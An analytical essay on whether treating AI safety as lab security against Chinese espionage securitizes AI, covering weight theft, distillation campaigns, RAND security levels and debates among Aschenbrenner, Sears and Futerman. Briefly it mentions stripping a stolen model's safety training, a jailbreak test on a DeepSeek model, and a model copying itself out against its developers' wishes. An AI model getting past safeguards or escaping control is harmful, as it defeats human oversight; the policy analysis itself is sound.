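# Securitization risk from framing AI safety as lab security and counter-espionage

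## Model weights, state espionage and the meaning of securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations coined the term at the end of the Cold War and have since applied it to migration, epidemics and climate change. Since about 2023, many people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that the urgent task is to stop hostile states, above all China, from stealing the most capable models. Critics worry that this argument can securitize AI by leading people to treat a danger to everyone as a contest between nations, and so bring government control, secrecy, military direction and a faster race between the United States and China.

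Whether the critics are right depends partly on what a spy could steal from an AI company and partly on how a danger becomes a matter of national security.

### What a spy could take

The AI model behind a chatbot is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. California's 2025 law on the most capable models, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and "that helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs".

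Producing the finished file is expensive. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, excluding the data and the accumulated engineering. Someone who copies the file avoids all of these costs. RAND named only two other things a thief would need, the computing power to run the model and its architecture. Computing power at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The architecture is the model's structure before training, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. A state could then run the model without the developer, though it would still need a great many chips to run thousands of copies.

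That last point is why theft matters for safety as well as for profit. A company that runs its model through its own service can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on protecting AI labs from state attackers, pointed out in the talk *Security* that thieves can also strip out the safety training the developer added before release.

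A lab can also lose research secrets, the methods by which it gets a better model out of the same chips and data. Thiergart noted that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. Stealing one does not give the thief a working model, but it speeds up the thief's own research and helps anyone who is planning sabotage. Research secrets are also harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing or blocking an unauthorised transfer, and most employees can work with the model through an interface that never exposes the file. An engineer can carry the architecture out in memory, RAND observed, and many engineers need to know it. Guarding research secrets therefore means controlling whom a lab hires, what they may publish and whom they may talk to, while guarding weights is largely a matter of controlling machines.

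Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights and so requires no break-in. Developers routinely do it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do it by posing as an ordinary customer, asking millions of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Better protection of the weights would not have prevented this. Anthropic's countermeasures were software that looks for suspicious patterns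 in the questions and stricter checks on who may open an account.

Governments have since joined the dispute. In September 2026 a joint warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), granted that distillation is a legitimate technique but described the Chinese firms' use of it as malicious and a threat to American technological leadership. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, as *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral practice that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The two governments describe the technique in much the same way, but they disagree about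 the facts of these campaigns and about whether such conduct is a matter of commerce or national security. Securitization theory was developed to study the second kind of disagreement.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The standard statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who became known as the Copenhagen School. The theory began with a 1989 working paper by Wæver. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* recounts how he attacked the common assumptions that threats exist as such before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not just reporting on a marriage. In the same way, an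 official who calls a development a security threat is claiming a right to use whatever means will stop it.

The 1998 book describes this as a sequence. First, a speaker declares that something faces a threat to its survival. The speaker may be a political leader, a bureaucracy, a lobbyist or a pressure group, so an AI company or a safety charity can fill the role. The thing the speaker says needs protecting is called the referent object. Most often it is a state, but it can be an economy, a religious community, a species or, in what scholars call macrosecuritization, humanity as a whole. Then an audience has to accept the claim. If it does, exceptional measures such as secrecy, emergency powers, force and the suspension of ordinary rules become legitimate. If it does not, the speaker has made what the theory calls a securitizing move, but it has failed.

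Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the contrast with terrorism and road deaths. After September 11, 2001, governments declared terrorism a threat to the survival of their societies. Enough of the public and its representatives agreed, and mass surveillance, limits on civil rights and years of war followed. Traffic accidents kill far more people every year, but they are handled through normal politics rather than exceptional measures such as detention without trial. Governments respond with speed limits, seat-belt laws and road budgets, and voters and legislators debate each of these and weigh it against cost and convenience.

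A danger such as terrorism can be real whether or not it is securitized. Proof that states are trying to steal AI models would therefore not by itself answer the critics, and the critics could prove that warnings about spying have bad political effects without showing that the threat is false.

Some ways of framing an issue fall between emergency and routine. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish talk of threats, which identifies an enemy and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, from talk of risks, which identifies conditions that might lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. They coded twenty-five American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and found that official texts could differ considerably. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, passages about regulation made up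 about 20 percent of the coded material and passages about militarization under 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were about 3 and 11 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. These counts measure vocabulary and cannot show whether the texts persuaded anybody.

The Copenhagen School generally considers securitization undesirable because it limits debate, and would rather see issues return to ordinary political bargaining. But some of the school's critics think climate change is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment, and one could think the same of AI. Showing that an issue has been securitized therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone is worse off.

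### Guarding a model and arguing for guarding it

Lab security is the practical work of protecting an AI company's weights, research secrets and systems from theft and sabotage. The security framing presents AI safety chiefly as a matter of guarding labs against theft and foreign spies. A lab can do security work without adopting that framing. Companies had a commercial reason to protect their models, as RAND noted, before anyone raised national security.

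California's SB 53 is a good example of protecting model weights without securitizing the issue. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The statute's definitions count theft of weights that results in death or injury as a critical safety incident, alongside loss of control over a model, and name no foreign country. The law protects people and property, and a state legislature passed it in the ordinary way, as legislatures pass laws on medicines and aircraft.

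In Anthropic's post on distillation, the account checks and detection software are lab security. Anthropic also argued there that foreign labs could feed the extracted abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that the campaigns strengthen the case for American export controls on chips. These arguments are the security framing, or at least a large part of it. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, goes further. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as national securitization because it presents the United States, as representative of the "free world", as threatened by rivals such as China. Most of the technical statements they read present humanity as what is threatened.

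Practice and framing overlap somewhat. Scholars who came after the Copenhagen School have argued, in Baele and Thomson's account, that practices can securitize an issue without any speech, because people learn what to fear from a border fence, a shared police database or a new specialist agency. The same could happen in an AI lab. The distinction between practice and framing is clearer for controls on machines than for controls on people. Sorting employees by citizenship has a great deal of political meaning, even if no executive ever mentions China, whereas encrypting a file and logging who opens it has little.

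### The critics' claim, link by link

Put as a causal chain, the critics' claim runs as follows:

1. People concerned with AI safety warn that a hostile state will steal the most capable models.
2. Audiences with power accept this as a threat to the nation.
3. Governments take exceptional powers over labs, research or trade as a result.
4. Safety suffers.

If the warning has been made and each later step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a one-in-three chance of happening. Harm could also come by a shorter route, if a company that believes there is a race cuts its own testing before any government acts.

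The warning is the easiest element to document because people publish it. Analysts still need to check who gave it and what they said was in danger. If the warnings came mainly from defence officials, or from companies with products to protect, then the safety community's choice of words did not start the process. The commission report with 696 references to China complicates the critics' argument because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells date it to 2019, years before warnings about stolen weights became common.

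Acceptance is much harder to observe. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, complain that the original theory gave no criteria for recognising it. There may also be several audiences, including the public, political elites, technical officials and scientists, and they may disagree. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion on the invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. So a poll showing that Americans rarely think about AI espionage would not rule out acceptance, and researchers should study the people able to grant the powers. It would be evidence of acceptance if those people began to repeat the theft argument after hearing it, but not if they treated it as routine cybersecurity, which would show that they had not accepted it.

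Hearings, memos and speeches from before a policy decision are better evidence that an audience was convinced than the change of policy itself. Some researchers have proposed treating the change as the sign of acceptance, but for the critics' claim this would be circular, because acceptance is supposed to explain the change.

Timing alone is weak evidence that the theft argument led to exceptional powers. The measure has to be exceptional, which a disclosure rule like California's is not, and the argument has to have made a difference to it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells name two other possible causes, the perception of geopolitical competition and the habits of military institutions, and both would push governments toward control of AI even if nobody had ever mentioned weights. An actual theft or a model with obvious military uses could do the same. The most informative cases would be a government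 that seized control without any spy scare, or a loud spy scare after which the government did nothing unusual.

Judging the harm to safety requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Shorter testing before release, fewer outside inspections, less published research and abandoned talks with foreign scientists would all support the critics if the new powers caused them. But the comparison also has to include the gains. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that an American order to protect weights from China, made for purely competitive reasons, could also keep dangerous models away from terrorists. They cite biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave up its programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the risk of a biological attack fell for everyone else too.

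## The case for guarding AI labs against state spies

The people who argue hardest for lab security want it in large part for safety, though protecting weights for purely competitive reasons might also make everyone safer incidentally. The best-known statement of their view is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner thought that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, by about 2027, and AI far beyond human ability soon afterwards. If so, a few labs in San Francisco and London were developing America's most important defence secrets while protecting them about as well as an ordinary software start-up protects its own.

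### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to secure their research secrets immediately and their weights within a few years. He thought a spy would gain little from stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it, but much more from stealing the weights of an AGI. Sufficiently secure data centres take years to design and build, so work on them had to begin well before there was an AGI to steal. Research secrets were more urgent because the labs were already working out the methods that an AGI would depend on. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Over several years, keeping those methods secret from China could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' costs perhaps threefold.

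Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model just as it becomes able to do AI research by itself. A company with such a model could set many copies to work on building a better one, which could then build a better one still, in a runaway process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Thieves who copied the weights at that moment could start the same process from the same point, even if they had been years behind. The American lead would vanish, and each side would fear that falling a few months behind meant a decisive military disadvantage. Aschenbrenner expected China to skip safety precautions to win and the United States to feel forced to do the same.

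The stolen model in this scenario might well be unreleased. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* likewise places the main risk in models that companies are still developing or using only internally.

On this view, a secure lead matters for safety because it gives a developer time to take precautions. With a lead of one or two years, a developer could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were doing what people intended. It could also direct them to work on defences against newly invented weapons, or give human decision-makers time to think. With a lead of only one or two months, it could do none of this without being overtaken.

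Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is a graphite measurement from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, wanted the result kept secret. Fermi at first thought the idea absurd but eventually agreed not to publish. The next year a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believed had doomed it. Fermi gave in to appeals rather than a government order, so the episode supports keeping secrets better than it supports putting the state in charge of them.

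Aschenbrenner nonetheless thought that only the state could secure the labs. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme by a private company, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made this its top priority, and that reducing the probability of theft to single digits would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner envisaged data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, with researchers working in rooms built for classified material under security clearances, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave".

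He argued that even if security slowed American labs by 10%, the country would be better off than if they moved at full speed and had everything stolen. But no company would accept that slowdown alone, because it might lose customers to a lab that did not. He also thought a crackdown would come anyway, once officials understood what was at stake, and would be far more disruptive if the labs had to start from nothing.

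### A scholar of secrecy and an AI company

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of excessive government secrecy and on whistleblowers, is a less likely advocate of secrecy. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to require labs by law to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it does nothing to stop a spy. In his view, leading labs resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs more than they resemble drug companies.

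He proposed stricter rules for more dangerous models. The great majority of models would be low-risk and remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate ones would have to run safety evaluations and publish information, while the state enforced secrecy for the weights and for new methods. High-risk models would require government-audited data centres and staff with federal clearances, and both the models and the methods for building them would be classified as state secrets. A model's risk level would depend partly on its capacity to plan strategically, act on its own or hold on to its goals under pressure, the last of which has more to do with losing control of an AI than with China.

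Arnold expected resistance from politicians who dislike regulation, but suggested that "the national security framing may attract enough support from defense-minded lawmakers" to overcome it. Few people recommend the framing so openly as a way to win support.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the case for an American lead in AI and imagines two versions of that year. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Anthropic argued that a race this close would push companies in both countries to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also worried about Chinese labs' own precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government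 test using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but wrote that the talks' prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because a lead brings influence. It cited no past negotiation in support. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrain, which is a reason to want evidence for its argument from other sources.

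Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both value an American lead in AI, but they disagree about how America might lose it. Aschenbrenner thought leaked research secrets were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. By 2026, when that period ended, Chinese labs were close behind, but Anthropic attributed this to their talent, smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Its paper hardly mentions theft of weights.

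### The argument without a national rival

Much of the case for guarding labs would stand even if countries were not competing. A terrorist group or criminal gang could steal a model and strip its safeguards, and nobody can recall a file once it has spread. By 2024, RAND knew of one leak, or two on a looser count, of models that were among the best of their day. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a foreign intelligence service.

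Isolating a data centre from outside networks would also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere if it began to act against its developers' wishes. For this reason, Aschenbrenner called security the first line of defence against uncontrolled AI.

Leaks also undermine caution. Suppose a company plans to test a new model for six months before releasing it. If a copy is stolen in the first week, the thief can use the model for months before anyone has measured its dangers, and the company has a strong reason to cut the tests short. An agreement among developers to pause has a similar weakness, because it does not bind a thief, who could keep improving a stolen copy of the best model. Even without a theft, each signatory might suspect another of secretly continuing with a stolen copy. An agreement that also limited the use of large numbers of chips would be stronger, since a thief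 needs chips to train the model further. But a pause that relied on developers' promises alone would depend heavily on their security.

### What it would take to stop a state

RAND's report is the main technical reference for this debate. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

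| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff reach weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
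| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

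A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the top level and is aimed at AI data centres, appeared in May 2026. Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, has proposed a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff procedures in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The programme is meant to give government and industry the option of protecting AI systems against the most capable states if that becomes strategically important.

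Research secrets need a different approach, because there is no single file to lock up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing them, some as simple as a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold a complete secret. Defending against the most capable states could mean isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, with government support for some of these measures. An engineer could therefore recommend a good deal of government involvement without ever having thought about the politics of China.

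### What thieves have taken so far

The best-documented theft was by a Google engineer, Linwei Ding. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted the material into a notes application on a company laptop and saved it as PDF files.

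In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to the case (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*,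 2026).

The Ding case is good evidence that an insider could take valuable secrets from a company with a large security budget. It is weak evidence that a state directed him. Ding took designs for chips and networking equipment, and details of the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but no model weights.

In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, listed two known thefts besides Ding's. In 2023 an intruder took information about how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal communication channels. This is the clearest example of stolen research secrets, and Toner did not attribute it to any state. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies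 training data to American labs. None of the three thefts involved model weights, and as of Toner's testimony, no state was publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights.

The evidence on distillation is more extensive. In the September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The companies got around bans on Chinese users by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers whose systems hide who is asking, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. They checked the answers for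 signs of deliberate tampering, which is one of the defences the agencies recommend.

The advisory is weaker on two points that matter for the security framing. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that it ordered them. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, a judgment they based largely on its scale and sophistication. Five months earlier, Toner had told the Senate that public information did not show how much distillation helped, and that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs kept up. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released it that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek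 models.

Some people believe China already has the weights. Arnold cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably has access to them. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was downloading American labs' research and code every night. Neither claim is evidence of a particular theft. But the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none occurred, because the most sophisticated intrusions often go undetected for years, and many national security experts told RAND that most of the state operations they knew of had never become public.

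The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against the idea that Claude's weights have been stolen. A company that had the weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, and would have much less reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts. China's intelligence services might have weights that they do not share with companies, but then the theft has not yet done much for China's AI industry.

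### Limits of the case on its own terms

Aschenbrenner's worst case depends on the thief's computing power, because an intelligence explosion requires a great many copies of the stolen model working at once, and each copy needs chips. Anthropic, citing an outside analysis, expected Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and wrote that talent, data and better methods are irrelevant without enough of it. If that is right, China could steal an automated researcher and still fall behind. Aschenbrenner believed that China might be able to outbuild the United States, which would make the theft decisive. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* makes a similar point to Anthropic's about Russia, which has too few chips to make money by selling access to a stolen model. A shortage of chips would do less to limit terrorists, who might need only one copy.

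Security also protects a lead only against theft. Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative", as Toner told the Senate, and she thought it would be a mistake to make policy as if their progress came only from theft. Even protecting weights perfectly would not stop them from inventing things, hiring people who know American methods or distilling models that anyone can pay to use.

If AGI is as close as Aschenbrenner thought and SL5 takes years to reach, the protection will also arrive late. He recognized that a lab on the verge of superintelligence without adequate security would have to either press ahead and risk handing the technology to China, or wait for the security work and risk losing the lead.

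The weakest step may be the last one, from having a lead to using it for safety. Critics dispute whether a country that is ahead would slow down at all, and Aschenbrenner's own account of the labs partly supports them. He said that a company will not accept even a 10% slowdown for security, because its American competitors would overtake it. Those competitors would remain if China were two years behind, and six months of safety testing would slow a company by far more than 10%. A lead over China would therefore allow time for testing only if the American labs agreed among themselves to use it that way, or a government made them.

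## How a shared danger is recast as a national threat

Some critics of the security framing think that a country that gains a lead in AI by treating it as a national emergency will be unwilling to use that lead to proceed more cautiously. They draw on the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist whose dissertation examined why states so often fail to act against dangers that could kill everyone. His theory concerns the first two steps in the sequence the critics describe, the warning and its acceptance.

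### Sears's theory

Sears thought that two stories compete whenever a technology seems able to destroy civilisation. In the first, the technology threatens humanity, and states should restrain themselves together, even if they give up some sovereignty. Telling this story is an attempt at macrosecuritization, because the referent object is humanity. The second story is national securitization, in which the danger is that a rival state will get the technology first or have more of it, and the nation must stay ahead to survive. Both stories describe an emergency, but the measures they support are hard to combine. For example, a government that is trying to build more bombs than its enemy will struggle to convince anyone that it wants to stop building them.

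No world government exists to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers in effect decide whether a danger is treated as a threat to humanity or to the nation. States may act together if these powers agree that humanity's survival comes first, but each looks after itself if they fear each other more than they fear the technology. Sears called the second outcome macrosecuritization failure, in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the subject warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way to survive it, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger.

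Sears argues that three conditions influence the outcome: how stable the balance of power is, what the most influential groups inside each country want, and what political leaders believe about the threat. A persuasive essay might change a leader's beliefs but can do little to change the balance of power.

Sears considered ten attempts to have something treated as a threat to humanity. The four that at least partly succeeded concerned biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities darkening and cooling the planet). The six that did not succeed were the international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. He studied three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiations over biological weapons from 1968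 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

American writing about AI gives some support to the idea that the two stories lead to different remedies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted which themes occurred together in twenty-five texts. Talk of an adversary coincided with militarization 18 times and with regulation once, while talk of catastrophe coincided with regulation 19 times and never with militarization. But they also found that the language of government texts seemed to depend on which body wrote them. A defence commission may talk about adversaries because that is its job, not because anyone persuaded it to.

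### Futerman's reading of *Situational Awareness*

Gideon Futerman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay soon after it appeared in 2024. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three referred to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity.

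Word counts like these are crude, and anyone writing for American officials would naturally talk about America. Futerman's stronger evidence is that Aschenbrenner's worst case was China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher. Someone trying to protect humanity would more typically present the superintelligent AI itself as the threat. The AI is just as dangerous in the theft scenario, but the reader's attention moves to who has it. Warnings about theft lend themselves to this shift because they involve a potential thief.

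Futerman granted that Aschenbrenner did not seem to be a simple nationalist. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the "free world" and probably believed that this would be good for everyone. But Futerman argued that such beliefs look much like national securitization in practice, as they did in the Cold War.

Futerman also disputed that the United States would use its lead for safety, arguing that to build AI as a government project, officials would first have to convince Congress and the security agencies that the nation's survival depended on supremacy. Once those people believed it, any slowdown would look like a gamble with survival, however far behind China was. Pausing to test the technology would require officials to undo the belief that had justified the project. Futerman cited two cases in which American institutions misjudged a race or carried on without one: the Cold War belief in a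 nonexistent "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the continuation of the Manhattan Project after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed.

These cases show that security institutions can keep racing without a serious competitor, though not that they always do. It also matters how long Aschenbrenner's plan requires caution. As one reader of Futerman's essay pointed out, Aschenbrenner was confident that researchers with a sufficient lead could solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, perhaps within months. If six months is enough, a president has to hold off impatient generals only briefly. If the work takes many years, or has no clear end, the government would have to stop treating AI as a race altogether, and Futerman's objection is much stronger.

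Futerman also worried about war. Aschenbrenner had suggested that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. A rival that believed this would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. Futerman thought the same fear might make an agreement easier, because no country could be sure of winning the race and each would have something to lose by provoking an attack.

He thought that lab security measures such as better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights could be useful, and that governments could easily pursue them through normal politics. California's law on protecting unreleased weights is an example. The most demanding measures are a harder case because they would probably need help from national security agencies. Legislators could still authorise and pay for that help in the ordinary way, but these agencies are the ones most used to thinking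 about foreign enemies.

### Is the failure built into the definition?

Futerman wrote that national securitization was "definitionally" dangerous if it led to macrosecuritization failure. A reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears defined failure as states not doing enough to reduce the danger, so by definition failure leaves the danger in place. But whether talking about national security causes that failure is an empirical question.

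Futerman accepted that he had worded this badly and agreed that the causal claim was the one to contest. He also called Sears's definition "quite slippery" and said he could imagine states taking effective action even if macrosecuritization failed. This concession matters for AI because the United States and China might each adopt strict testing rules for domestic reasons, without ever agreeing that humanity was in danger. Macrosecuritization would then have failed, but the world might be about as safe as if it had succeeded.

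### Ten disputed cases

Ten cases are too few to establish a general rule, and scholars disagree about how to classify them. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a colleague's tribute, doubts that the treaty banning biological weapons was a success, because the Soviet Union broke it and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests that Sears might have added the superpowers' agreement to limit ballistic missile defences to his list of successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. Their view would rule out at least two of Sears's four successes, those concerning the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear winter.

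If Sears's classification is right, some of the successes are hard to reconcile with Futerman's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons and to ban biological ones while each treated the other as a mortal enemy. So a government can regard a rival as a threat to its survival and still cooperate with it against a particular danger. Both superpowers also had selfish reasons to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, so on that issue the interests of the nation and of humanity coincided. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also accept that the two kinds of securitization can operate together, although they think competition between states often undermines the cooperation a global danger requires.

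The cases also don't establish that talk of national survival makes leaders unwilling to sign treaties. Rivalry between great powers could cause both, in which case changing the talk would achieve little. Sears's theory leaves room for this, because the balance of power is one of his three conditions. What governments would have to give up may matter too. They gave up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer when industry could replace them, but a technology that might decide a war has no obvious substitute.

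Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer an explanation of failure that does not depend on rivalry between particular states. A threat to humanity's survival implies that human history might end, whereas modern states assume that they will continue indefinitely. Anyone who takes the threat seriously may therefore challenge the system of sovereign states. Policymakers within that system prefer to think of nuclear weapons or climate change as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov found this tendency in debates about atomic energy in the 1940s and climate cooperation from 1987 to 1992. If they are right, dropping all mention of China would remove only one of the obstacles to an agreement on AI.

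### What else could safety advocates say?

Several readers agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives but doubted that Futerman had a workable one. One of them still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about the best course, but said neither side's analysis came close to settling the matter. Another expected Donald Trump to win the 2024 election and thought national security officials might be the only people able to interest Republicans in AI safety.

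Futerman was also pessimistic about what a second Trump administration would do for humanity as a whole, but he did not think this made Aschenbrenner's approach the next best option. Republicans care about things other than national security, he said, and a security emergency could damage the ordinary AI safety work already under way, such as technical standards, safety tests and legal obligations. He also gave reasons to think that experts could persuade governments of a threat to humanity. They had some success with the ozone hole and nuclear winter. People who worry about advanced AI have more money than the physicists who campaigned for control of the bomb, and some already hold influential posts. The leading AI companies have publicly said that their products might endanger humanity, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did. A halt to AI development would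 also directly affect far fewer people than a rapid end to fossil fuels.

These are reasons to think that persuasion is possible, but a legislator would still not know what to propose. Futerman admitted that he had not fully defended either a slowdown or the prospects for protecting humanity as a whole. His warning about the national framing could be correct even if no good alternative exists.

Speaking for humanity is not necessarily safe either. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) reply to an essay in which Sears proposed making humanity's survival the aim of security policy. They ask who would decide what humanity is and what it needs. They think a powerful country, or an international elite of security experts, could present its own interests as everyone's and claim emergency powers to pursue them. As an example of where such thinking can lead, they cite a 2019 paper in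 which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers constant surveillance of the whole world's population as a way to stop a few people from using catastrophic technologies.

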